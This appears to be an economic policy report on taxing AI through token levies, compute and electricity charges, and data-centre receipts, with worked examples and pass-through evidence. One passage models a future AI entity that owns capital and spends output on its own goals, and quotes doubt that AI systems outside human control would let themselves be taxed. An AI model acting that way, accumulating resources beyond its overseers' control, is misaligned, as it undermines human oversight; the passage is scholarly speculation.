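Representatives Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August 2026. Its official purpose is "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" and to set up a Work Protection Administration, but the tax isn't a fixed sum per token.

PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* explains the calculation. Once a year, a company works out two amounts and pays the larger:

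- a percentage of the fair market value of the tokens it processed, starting at 2%
- a percentage of what it received for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies, starting at 3%

The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%. Above that, both rates rise according to formulas in the bill. The bill measures unemployment using U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them.

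The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to qualifying foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. The bill excludes some research and non-profit uses. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the payers as big AI companies. For an open-weight model, the company running it would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. The tax would cover transactions starting a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

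In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said he wanted the two calculations to stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token". The table shows whether they would do so for the invented group at the starting rates, assuming that the market value of tokens stays at $5 per million.

| Case | Market value of reported tokens | Reported AI revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
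|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group sells 400 trillion tokens | $2 billion | $2 billion | $40 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| It also gives away 300 trillion | $3.5 billion | $2 billion | $70 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| It sells 400 trillion but reports half of them | $1 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| It sells 400 trillion but moves half the revenue into bundles | $2 billion | $1 billion | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million |
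| It does both | $1 billion | $1 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |

For a company that sells its tokens at market prices, the tax is 3% of revenue. The token calculation applies only when the tokens' market value is more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. This will mostly affect companies that give AI away or include it in other products.

The rule protects against each trick separately. Under-reporting tokens saves the group nothing, because it still owes 3% of its revenue. Moving half its revenue into bundles saves it $20 million, compared with $30 million under a 3% revenue levy alone. But a group that did both would cut its tax in half.

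Fair market value is harder to determine than the token count. Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, which might describe a word, a byte or a pixel. This vagueness matters less than the problem of valuation, since twice as many tokens at half the value give the same total. But officials need a price even for tokens that nobody bought. At Meta's two prices, the 2% charge on a billion tokens a day would be $9,831 or $754 a year. A company that runs a model without selling access to it would have no price of its own to report.

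Taking the larger amount therefore solves the problem of shrinking token counts, but officials must check two valuations instead of one. It also charges companies for services that bring in little money. If a company earned $100 million from AI and processed tokens worth $1 billion, mostly for free users, it would owe $20 million, a fifth of its revenue. Legislators who want to charge for free AI may accept that, but those who only want to prevent companies from manipulating the token count could use the revenue calculation alone.

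Casar also wants the tax to slow automation. In MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), a longer version of the same interview, he says the country should remove incentives to automate jobs and give workers time to adjust. A 3% rate is unlikely to slow automation much. If an employer can replace a $60,000 worker with $6,000 of AI services, the tax adds at most $180. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy quotes, warn that a tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope".

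Higher unemployment would raise the rate, and with it the money for public jobs. Even at the starting rate, Anthropic alone would owe $510 million for the third quarter if all of its revenue counted. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, underestimates that rate when she says the bill will raise little if the predicted job losses never come. The rate would also rise when jobs were lost to an ordinary recession rather than to AI. In a banking crisis, AI companies would face a higher rate just as their customers were cutting back.

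## Charges on compute, chips and data centres

Governments can avoid counting tokens by charging for the machines that produce them. Much of the evidence then comes from chip makers, utilities and data-centre operators, who don't always share the provider's interest in a low bill. But a charge on computing power is a charge on a provider's costs, and economists have long objected to raising money that way.

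### Five things to measure

A compute charge can apply to operations, chip-hours, chip purchases, electricity or data-centre revenue. The invented group spends $1 billion a year on computing to serve its customers in the levying country. Suppose each of its chips rents for $2.50 an hour, costs $40,000 to buy, lasts five years and draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the group's model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token.

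| Measure | Amount in one year | Charge that raises $60 million | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8 × 10²⁵ | 75 cents per 10¹⁸ operations | The developer and the host |
| Chip-hours | 400 million | 15 cents per hour | The data-centre operator |
| Chip purchases | $400 million | 15% | Chip makers, server makers and customs |
| Electricity | 600 million kilowatt-hours | 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | The utility |
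| Data-centre revenue | $1 billion | 6% | The operator and its customers |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers usually estimate the number of operations instead of metering it. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes when answering, and roughly six when training. To calculate the charge, officials would therefore need the model's size and token count, which many developers keep secret. A company could lower its bill by using a smaller model, activating only part of a large one for each token, or storing answers to common questions. It could also understate the model's size.

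A charge per chip-hour could use existing records, because cloud companies already bill many customers that way. But it would treat an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one that does three times the work, so it would encourage companies to buy the fastest chips available.

Chip purchases are easy to trace because few companies make advanced AI chips. But buyers could avoid or delay the charge by stocking up before it began, keeping old chips longer or putting new ones in another country. The revenue would also be uneven. If the group replaced all 50,000 of its chips in one year, it would owe $300 million that year and nothing for the next four.

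A utility owns the electricity meter and gains nothing by under-reporting. But electricity makes up only 6% of the group's computing bill, so a charge on it would have to double the price of power to raise $60 million. Representative Salinas's proposed charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $6 million. A company could respond by buying more efficient chips or by generating its own power on site. A California Senate bill would deal with on-site generation by raising taxes on the natural gas that data centres burn to make electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* (2026).

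A charge on data-centre revenue applies to what operators invoice their customers. A company that runs its models in its own data centre has no such invoices, so the charge favours owning a data centre over renting space in one. Like an electricity charge, it also covers computing unrelated to AI, such as photo storage.

### When a model needs less computing

Suppose the group releases a new model that gives the same answers with half the operations, and customers go on paying $2 billion a year. At 75 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, the group's compute charge falls from $60 million to $30 million, while a 3% levy on revenue still raises $60 million. The government could double the compute rate, but a competitor still using the old design would then owe $120 million for the same service.

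Conversely, a model that reasons at length before answering may use ten times as many operations, and its provider would owe ten times as much whether or not customers paid more for the result.

A 6% charge would only slightly increase the group's already strong incentive to economise on computing, an effect supporters might welcome. If costs fall in proportion, halving its computing saves $500 million a year without the charge and $530 million with it.

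### Training and inference

Training happens before a model earns revenue and without users waiting for responses, so a developer can do it wherever power and chips are cheapest. Inference is easier to tie to a country's users, although a provider can answer many requests from abroad with little delay.

A charge on training would give most of the money to the few countries with large AI data centres. A country with a tenth of a provider's customers but none of its training would collect nothing. A charge on inference would spread the revenue more widely, but the money would still go to the countries where the servers are unless the law allocated it by customer location.

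Developers can also substitute between training and inference compute. They can train a small model for longer than usual instead of using a larger one that costs more to run, or let a model reason for longer instead of training a larger one. A charge on training alone would therefore favour models that use more computing for each answer, while a charge on inference alone would favour longer training.

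The boundary between training and inference is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and then adjusts it based on the results. The attempts are inference, but they take place during training. Developers also use one model to write training material for another. If training and inference were charged at different rates, companies would have good reason to classify this work under the lower rate.

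### The case for leaving business inputs untaxed

The main economic objection comes from a 1971 theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume and leave what businesses buy from one another untaxed.

Suppose a hospital can process a batch of insurance claims with $100 of computing or $104 of clerical work, so it chooses computing. A 6% compute charge raises the price of computing to $106, and the hospital switches to clerks. The government collects nothing, and the same work now uses $4 more of labour and materials. A tax on what patients pay for treatment would have raised money without giving the hospital a reason to choose the costlier method.

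If the hospital had kept using computing, it would have had to recover the charge, most likely through its prices, which the government could have taxed directly. An input tax can therefore do little that a tax on final products can't, and it pushes businesses towards wasteful production methods. Taxes on final products still distort what people buy and how much they work, but they leave production efficient.

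The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The government can tax every final product, at whatever rate it chooses.
- Businesses compete and can't set prices by themselves.
- Businesses earn no pure profit, meaning profit beyond what was needed to attract the investment, or the government taxes that profit away.
- Production causes no harm to outsiders that prices leave out, or another tax already covers the harm.

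In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply the theorem to AI. They classify compute and robots as capital, because companies can build more of either and use them to produce other things. Taxing them would discourage investment. Tokens can be either an input or a final product, depending on the buyer, so Korinek and Lockwood exempt token sales between businesses. In a shorter article, they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

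It is hard to apply a compute charge differently to consumer and business use, because the same server may handle both. If consumers account for $600 million of the invented group's $2 billion in local revenue, and computing divides in the same proportion, $42 million of a $60 million compute charge falls on business use.

Korinek and Lockwood also prove that, for capital in general, any tax on the normal return (the return investors need to make a project worthwhile) can be replaced in a way that leaves nobody worse off and at least one household better off. The government raises the tax on consumption to make up the lost revenue and adjusts the tax on wages so that an extra hour of work buys as much as before.

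The gain arises because a tax on investment returns takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. If the government takes a fifth of each year's return, the $100 grows to $324, so the saver has 25% less to spend. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share whenever the saver spends the money.

The proof assumes, among other things, that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability doesn't change. Economists also disagree about how much such results should guide policy. Korinek and Lockwood note that Diamond himself, in a 2011 paper with Emmanuel Saez, recommended taxing capital income without exempting the normal return. But a general tax on capital income is easier to defend than a compute charge because it doesn't single out one kind of equipment.

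When he gave this advice, Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The Brookings Institution disclosed this alongside the shorter article and said Anthropic had no input into the analysis. He has since joined the company's economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia, as Campus Technology reported in *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic buys a lot of computing power and would benefit if governments left it untaxed. But the theorem is more than fifty years old, and the same reasoning leads Korinek and Lockwood to favour taxing the subscriptions that Anthropic sells to consumers.

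### If AI systems keep the resources

The advice changes in what Korinek and Lockwood call the second stage. In the first stage, AI replaces much human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments can tax consumption. In the second, AI systems produce most of the output, and a consumption tax would miss the growing share they use for their own purposes, such as building more data centres and power plants.

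Korinek and Lockwood model this stage with one AI entity that owns all the capital. Each year the entity spends part of its output on its own goals, and the government can't tax that part. The government takes a share of the rest and gives it to people, and the entity reinvests what remains. Taking more lets people consume more now but slows the growth of what they can receive later. Korinek and Lockwood compare the choice to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

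In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. Suppose the entity starts the year with $100 of capital and has $120 after its own spending. The government takes $4.80, leaving $115.20 to grow. The $4.80 is about a quarter of the year's $20 gain, so the tax is heavier than a 4% income tax.

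The best rate also depends on how much people value steady consumption from year to year. If they value it more, the rate in this example rises to about 11%, and the government takes almost $13 and leaves about $107.

This second-stage tax would cover all the entity's capital, including power plants and robots. A compute charge could be part of it, but Korinek and Lockwood would still exempt computing used for AI development. Their model therefore gives little support for a charge on training, even in an economy that AI dominates.

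That economy hasn't arrived. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Korinek told Cole (2026) that "from big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet". He also said that fully automating AI research could bring explosive growth within as little as three years. Governments that accept both statements might prepare a capital tax without charging it yet.

The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) discussed an earlier draft of the paper in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*. He pointed out that most countries already tax capital, so extending those taxes would be less radical than the theory suggests. He also argued that taxes help people accept an economic system as legitimate. If a few owners of AI became enormously rich, the public acceptance gained by taxing their capital might outweigh the lost investment, and with so much wealth, some lost investment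 would matter less.

Weinzierl's argument supports taxes on AI's owners more clearly than taxes on the equipment it runs on. A compute charge would also apply to a struggling start-up that rents chips and makes no profit.

He also questioned whether the second stage makes sense if people no longer control the AI systems. Such systems would have no obvious reason to let anyone tax them, but the model assumes that the government can still collect.

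### Market power, rents and harm

The theorem's conditions often fail in practice, but the failures don't all favour a compute charge.

Nvidia's market power lets it sell its leading chips for far more than they cost to make. These high prices already lead customers to use less computing than they would in a competitive market, and an added charge could reduce their use further. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax the chip maker's rents, meaning returns above the minimum it needed to justify investing. In theory, such a tax leaves the maker's decisions unchanged, but officials have to separate rents from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

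Providers can earn rents too, for example from data that nobody else has, but a compute charge captures them poorly. Suppose two providers each spend $1 billion on computing, and one earns $1 billion in rents while the other earns $20 million. A 6% charge costs each of them $60 million, which is 6% of the first provider's rents and three times the second's.

Korinek and Lockwood find that governments should tax capital more heavily when officials can't tell rents from normal returns and can't raise consumption taxes further. This result supports a broad tax on corporate profits or capital, but only weakly supports a charge on computing, because a company's rents may have little to do with how many chips it uses.

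Harm to outsiders is a better reason. Data centres can raise local electricity prices, strain water supplies and make noise, and economists generally favour taxing such harms. The tax should then apply as directly as possible to whatever causes the harm. Ramzanali lists an emissions tax and a water fee among the options for data centres. With these, a site that burns gas or draws on a dry river would pay more than one that doesn't, whereas a charge per operation would treat them alike.

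Some harms depend on what a model can do, which can be roughly gauged from the number of operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can use the threshold to decide which models to examine. To set a charge for the harm, they would also need a credible estimate of the damage each further operation causes, and nobody has one. Korinek and Lockwood leave these harms out of their analysis.

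Korinek and Lockwood mention one more exception. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that when governments find it costly to compensate displaced workers, taxing technology that replaces labour can steer companies towards tools that help workers. A compute charge could do some of this, but it would also apply to computing used to design medicines or help nurses write notes. Korinek and Lockwood add that steering would stop working once human labour had lost most of its value.

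Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on capital as a secondary option where consumption taxes are limited, and the United States has no national consumption tax. A compute charge is therefore easier to defend there than in Europe, which already has VAT. But Congress could tax consumers' AI subscriptions without creating a full VAT. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to achieve.

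### Senator Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts

The most developed American proposal for this base comes from Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. The white paper *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, August 2026) describes a tax at a "low single-digit rate" on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States.

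Small local operators would be exempt unless they sold to one of the largest cloud companies. Small corporate IT departments that serve only their own staff would also be exempt, provided the business doesn't sell AI or cloud services. Most operators, but not the largest companies, would get relief for older equipment, because the construction boom began around the end of 2023. If a data centre had $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%.

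The staff also propose a minimum base for companies that own their data centres and do not invoice themselves for using them. Officials would calculate it by adding up a share of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's spending on rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay the charge on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was larger.

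Suppose the invented group spends $1 billion on computing, with $600 million going to buildings and equipment and $400 million to running them. With a 15% margin, its minimum taxable receipts are $1.15 billion, and a 3% tax raises $34.5 million. If the group claimed that its data-centre subsidiary earned only $500 million from the rest of the company, it would still owe $34.5 million instead of $15 million. For such a group, a tax on receipts is in effect a tax on the cost of computing.

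As an example, the staff suggest applying the minimum to companies with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, measured at original cost. It would also apply to any data centre where one customer uses more than half the services, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data centres, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by renting everything from a friendly operator.

Wyden would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate deduction of investment costs. Korinek and Lockwood explain that this deduction can amount to a subsidy, because a company that borrows to buy equipment and deducts both the full price at once and the interest can face an effective tax rate below zero on the investment. The production efficiency argument against taxing computing also applies to subsidising it. But ending the deduction only for data centres would favour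 other equipment, and Leddy found that experts across the political spectrum wanted the tax code to stay neutral.

On 23 October Wyden released a discussion draft of the legislative text for the tax and the repeals, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supports the tax and also wants a federal charge on data centres' energy use.

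### Could the tax take all the profit?

Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Senator Wyden's AI tax could push data centre tax rates above 100%. Michel uses the Tax Foundation's model of a $1 billion data centre in twelve American locations. The data centre has revenue of $220 million and a 15% margin, so its profit before tax is $33 million. Existing taxes take from 24% of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California.

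A 3% tax on $220 million is $6.6 million, or 20% of profit. This raises the total to 44% in Charlotte and 100% in Santa Clara. Michel finds that with a 10% margin, the total passes 100% in four of the twelve locations and 90% in eight.

The arithmetic is right, but several assumptions make the result look worse:

- **Local taxes.** Most of the burden in Santa Clara comes from taxes on property, equipment and electricity. Existing taxes there cost $26.4 million, which is already more than the $22 million the data centre would earn at a 10% margin. The income-tax part would fall with profit, but the rest mostly wouldn't.
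- **Deductions.** Michel counts the full $6.6 million as an extra cost. Businesses can usually deduct excise taxes from taxable income. At the federal rate of 21%, the net cost would be $5.2 million, and the total in Santa Clara would be about 96%.
- **Older equipment.** The existing tax rates are for an established data centre. If half its assets dated from before 2024 and it didn't belong to one of the largest operators, it would owe $3.3 million instead of $6.6 million.
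- **Prices.** The calculation assumes that the operator absorbs the whole tax. It could cover the tax by raising prices about 3.1%, if customers accepted the increase.

Michel is right that the tax would fall hardest on operators with thin margins, although Wyden's staff want the largest and richest companies to bear most of it. The deemed minimum doesn't help with this, because a large company making a loss would still owe tax on an assumed profit.

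### Charges on electricity and chip exports

Virginia has more data centres than any other state. In June 2026, its lawmakers sent the governor a budget with the country's first electricity tax on data centres, according to *Virginia Budget Keeps Data Center Break But Adds Energy Tax* (Koklanaris, 2026). The state Senate had earlier proposed a fee on data centres' diesel generators that would have risen with the generators' capacity. Such a fee applies to backup equipment even when it is idle, so it depends little on how much computing a data centre does.

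The budget kept Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which was worth nearly $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The state would therefore make electricity more expensive for data centres while keeping their equipment cheap. That encourages operators to buy more energy-efficient chips, but gives them less reason to reduce the number they buy.

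The US federal government has charged for some advanced chips, mainly those bound for other countries. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. That December President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip for a 25% share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, exempting those for American data centres. Chips made in Taiwan would enter the United States on their way to China and incur the tariff there.

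The tariff on $1 billion of chips comes to $250 million. It raises the cost of computing for foreign buyers but not for American providers, so it does little to make those providers pay for public goods at home.

### If the servers move abroad

If all the servers for local customers are in the levying country, a 6% charge on the invented group's $1 billion in computing costs raises the same $60 million as a 3% levy on its $2 billion in revenue. The table shows how this changes when the servers are elsewhere. The last row assumes that the group spends $10 billion on inference worldwide and that the country hosts 40% of it.

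| Computing in the levying country | 6% compute charge | 3% levy on local AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All the servers for local customers ($1 billion) | $60 million | $60 million |
| Half of them ($500 million) | $30 million | $60 million |
| None | $0 | $60 million |
| Servers for local and many foreign customers ($4 billion) | $240 million | $60 million |

A compute charge suits countries that host many data centres, as long as companies keep them there. Most countries import much of their AI, so they would collect little from the charge.

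With a 6% charge on computing at home, a company saves money by computing abroad if the cost there, including sending data both ways, is less than 6% above the home cost before the charge. The company can send some requests to servers abroad and build its next data centre there, though it can't move an existing one. Differences in electricity prices, construction delays or access to chips could easily outweigh the charge.

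Wyden's staff haven't decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. They suggest that America's lead in advanced data centres and barriers unrelated to tax may keep companies from leaving. But data centres in space would owe the tax on services to American customers. If an operator claimed that its satellites were foreign, American customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments.

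Congress could apply the same withholding rule to data centres in other countries. The hypothetical group would then owe $60 million on computing for local customers wherever its servers were. But officials would have to determine which computing served those customers and, for a group that runs its own servers abroad, price that computing without an invoice.

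## Who bears the cost

A 3% levy on the invented group's $2 billion of local AI revenue and a 6% charge on its $1 billion of computing both raise about $60 million, but customers may pay more under one than the other. A provider that owes a levy can raise its prices, accept a lower profit, or pay less to its suppliers and staff. Nobody has measured how a levy on AI providers divides among customers, owners, suppliers and staff. Irwin and colleagues list pass-through among the questions that still need economic modelling. For now, the best guides are economic theory and the record of digital services taxes.

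### When sellers compete on price

Economists measure how strongly people respond to prices with elasticities. If customers buy 2% less when the price rises by 1%, their demand elasticity is 2, ignoring the minus sign. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer when the price rises by 1%. For a small levy in a competitive market:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

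Suppose many hosts run the same open-weight model, with a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1. Pass-through is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. If the government charges 20 cents per million tokens, customers pay 15 cents more and hosts keep 5 cents less.

When chips are scarce, hosts can't offer many more tokens at any price. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, pass-through falls to 20%, and the same charge adds only 4 cents to the price. But pass-through is this low only if the levy covers most of the world market. If one small country charges it alone, hosts can use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere, so they have little reason to accept less from that country. Its customers would bear nearly all of the levy.

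Over time, hosts can buy more chips, so supply becomes more elastic. If each extra token costs the same to serve and competition has already pushed the price down to that cost, hosts have to pass on the whole levy or make a loss. The market for open-weight models is moving in this direction. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 offering some of the same models. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated that hosts charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips for two of Meta's Llama models.

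### When one seller sets the price

The developer of a leading closed model has more control over its price. If it charges price p and has unit cost c, a revenue levy at rate t leaves it a profit of (1 − t)p − c on each unit, which equals (1 − t) × [p − c/(1 − t)]. The levy therefore affects its choice of price the same way as a rise in unit cost from c to c/(1 − t).

The invented group charges $5 per million tokens and spends $2.50 on average on the computing to serve them. Suppose $2.00 of that varies with the number of tokens served, and the rest pays for capacity the group would keep anyway. A 3% levy on revenue then has the same effect on its price as an increase in the variable cost from $2.00 to about $2.06. If the group is a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve, it passes on half of that increase, raising its price by about 3 cents. The levy is about 15 cents per million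 tokens, so customers pay about a fifth of it through higher prices.

If the unit cost were zero, a 3% revenue levy wouldn't change the price, because the price that maximizes revenue also maximizes the 97% the provider keeps. A per-unit charge would still raise the price, because the provider would owe more with each sale. The table compares the two charges, with pass-through in brackets.

| Seller | Price rise from a 3% revenue levy | Price rise from a charge of 15 cents per million tokens |
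|---|---|---|
| Competing hosts that charge their unit cost of $2.00 | 6.2 cents (100%) | 15 cents (100%) |
| Monopolist, unit cost $2.00, straight-line demand | 3.1 cents (20%) | 7.5 cents (50%) |
| Monopolist, unit cost $2.00, constant demand elasticity | 15.5 cents (100%) | 37.5 cents (250%) |
| Monopolist, no unit cost, straight-line demand | 0 (0%) | 7.5 cents (50%) |

The two monopolists with a unit cost of $2.00 start with the same price, sales and elasticity (about 1.67). They differ only in how customers respond as the price rises further. With a straight-line demand curve, customers become more sensitive at higher prices, which limits the increase. When elasticity is constant, customers don't become more sensitive, so the monopolist marks up the per-unit charge just as it marks up its other costs. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the demand for AI, so theory alone doesn't determine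 whether customers would pay a fifth of a revenue levy or all of it.

A monopolist still bears a cost when pass-through is high. In the straight-line case, the group's profit falls by about $60 million and customers pay about $12 million more for what they still buy. With constant elasticity, customers pay about $59 million more, but the group still loses about $59 million because its sales fall by 5%. The group had already chosen its most profitable price, so raising it further recovers very little.

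### Percentage and per-unit charges compared

Daniel Suits and Richard Musgrave showed in 1953 that a percentage charge on a monopolist leads to a lower price than a per-unit charge that raises the same revenue. Sofia Delipalla and Michael Keen extended the comparison in 1992 to markets with a few competing sellers. In a fully competitive market, percentage and per-unit charges that raise the same revenue have the same effect.

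The difference arises because a percentage levy takes part of every price increase. If the group raises its price by $1, it keeps 97 cents under a 3% levy but the full $1 under a per-unit charge. With straight-line demand, a charge of 15.3 cents per million tokens would raise the same revenue as the 3% levy, but would increase the price by 7.7 cents instead of 3.1.

A compute charge works like a per-unit charge because the bill doesn't depend on what customers pay. At 6%, it adds 12 cents to the group's unit cost of $2.00, and the price rises by 6 cents. If providers have market power, a government that wants to raise about $60 million with the smallest price increase should therefore prefer the revenue levy.

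Suits and Musgrave's result assumes a fixed product, but AI developers keep improving their models. A percentage levy takes a share of the extra revenue that a better model earns. An improvement that costs $98 million and brings in $100 million is worth making without a levy, but not with a 3% levy. A per-unit levy doesn't rise when a developer charges more for better tokens, so it doesn't reduce the gain from the higher price.

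Providers also sell several versions at once. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes plans with different token budgets, which customers choose between based on how much they expect to use. A seller may limit its cheap plan so that heavy users buy the expensive one. D'Annunzio and Russo, in *Taxation, Revenue Sharing and Price Discrimination*, find that percentage taxes can reduce this problem and leave customers better off, provided the rate rises with the size or quality of the version, which it doesn't under a flat 3% levy.

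### What companies did about digital services taxes

Google and Meta both add digital services taxes to advertisers' bills, based on where people see the adverts. The table takes Google's rates from its *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*, which covers one of its advertising services, and Meta's rates from Tuoi Tre News' *Meta to charge advertisers a fee to offset Europe's digital taxes*.

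| Country | Tax rate | Google, December 2026 | Google, from January 2027 | Meta, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| UK | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Google added these charges years before Meta did. It introduced its British and Austrian surcharges in November 2020 and its French one in May 2021, according to Google's *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*. Meta covered the cost itself until July 2026. Google removes a surcharge when the tax ends, as it did for adverts in India and Canada.

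Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, a year after announcing a similar increase in France, according to Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?*. Amazon said of the French tax that it had "no choice but to pass it down", Tax Notes reported. Michel writes in *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* that Apple adjusted what app developers received in Britain, France and Italy to reflect the tax, but raised app prices in Turkey. In the first three countries, Apple was passing the cost back to its suppliers, the developers.

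A surcharge on an invoice doesn't prove that the customer bears the tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction. An advertiser with €10,000 to spend can respond to a 3% surcharge by bidding only €9,709 for adverts. If every advertiser did this, Google would bear the cost even though the surcharge appeared on every bill.

Before France introduced its digital services tax, an impact assessment forecast that consumers would bear 55% of the cost, businesses that used the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies 5%. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, cites this forecast and adds evidence from trade between 2005 and 2023. After countries adopted digital services taxes, their imports of digital services fell relative to imports of other services. Higher prices would explain the fall, but Hebous and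 colleagues caution that the trade figures don't cleanly identify who bore the cost.

### The Amazon studies

The most detailed price evidence comes from Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*. They collected 14 of Amazon's price lists for storing, packing and delivering other sellers' goods, covering December 2017 to February 2022. They compared fees in France, Italy, Spain and the UK, which introduced taxes at different times, with fees in Germany, which had no such tax.

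The study tested whether shoppers paid more by comparing outside sellers' prices with Amazon's prices for the same products. The taxes cover the fees that outside sellers pay but not Amazon's own sales. The comparison used more than 10 million monthly prices from the year before and the year after each tax began.

| Country | Tax rate | Estimated rise in Amazon's fees | Extra cost to shoppers for each €1 or £1 of tax |
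|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2.5% | €1.08 to €2.27 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6% (not statistically significant) | €0.16 to €1.07 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | €1.71 to €2.71 |
| UK | 2% | 6.8% | £1.32 to £2.73 |

The average rise in fees depends on the statistical method. In the main estimate, each percentage point of tax raised fees by 0.5%, which implies that Amazon passed on half of the tax. Other methods gave an average rise of 2% to 5%. In the 2026 version of the paper, Langenmayr and Muddasani conclude that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full tax in most countries.

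The British estimate is more than three times the tax, so something else probably raised fees there too. Britain was leaving the EU's single market at the time, and the pandemic was disrupting deliveries everywhere. The figures for shoppers also depend on Amazon's commission on each sale, which Langenmayr and Muddasani couldn't track and assumed was 15% of the price throughout. If Amazon raised its commission, or if sellers rounded prices up to the next 99 cents, the tax would appear to have cost shoppers more than it raised. But if Amazon raised its own prices as its competitors' prices rose, the comparison would understate the effect.

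Shoppers don't always bear this much of the cost when Amazon raises its fees. Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two fee increases that affected only some products, and found that consumers bore about 45% of the cost and sellers bore more. Because these results differ, it is hard to apply a single pass-through rate from these studies to AI.

### How far AI resembles these markets

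Amazon's delivery service is a closer comparison for AI than adverts are, because each parcel costs money to deliver, just as each answer from a model costs money to generate. Showing one more advert costs a platform almost nothing, so in theory a revenue tax might not change its prices at all. EconoFact's *The US* gives this as a reason why digital services taxes could fall on companies instead of consumers.

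A seller who leaves Amazon loses access to its shoppers. A Canadian seller told The Logic that Amazon had passed on Canada's tax while the other marketplaces the company used hadn't, but those mattered less to the business. Software developers can replace an AI model more easily. On OpenRouter, they do it by changing one line of text (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*). But most make little use of this option. Demirer and colleagues found that at least half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one.

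### How AI customers respond to prices

Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run demand elasticity just above 1 by comparing daily changes in the prices that different hosts charged for the same model. They warn that they couldn't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. At an elasticity of 1.1, a host that raises its price by 3% while other hosts hold theirs loses about 3.3% of its sales. A levy would raise every host's costs at once, so customers would have less reason to leave any one host.

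The estimate probably understates how much customers respond to price over a longer period. A profit-maximising seller facing a demand elasticity of 1.1 would charge 11 times its unit cost, but the hosts of the Llama models charged less than twice the cost of their chips. A seller that charges twice its cost behaves as if the elasticity were about 2.

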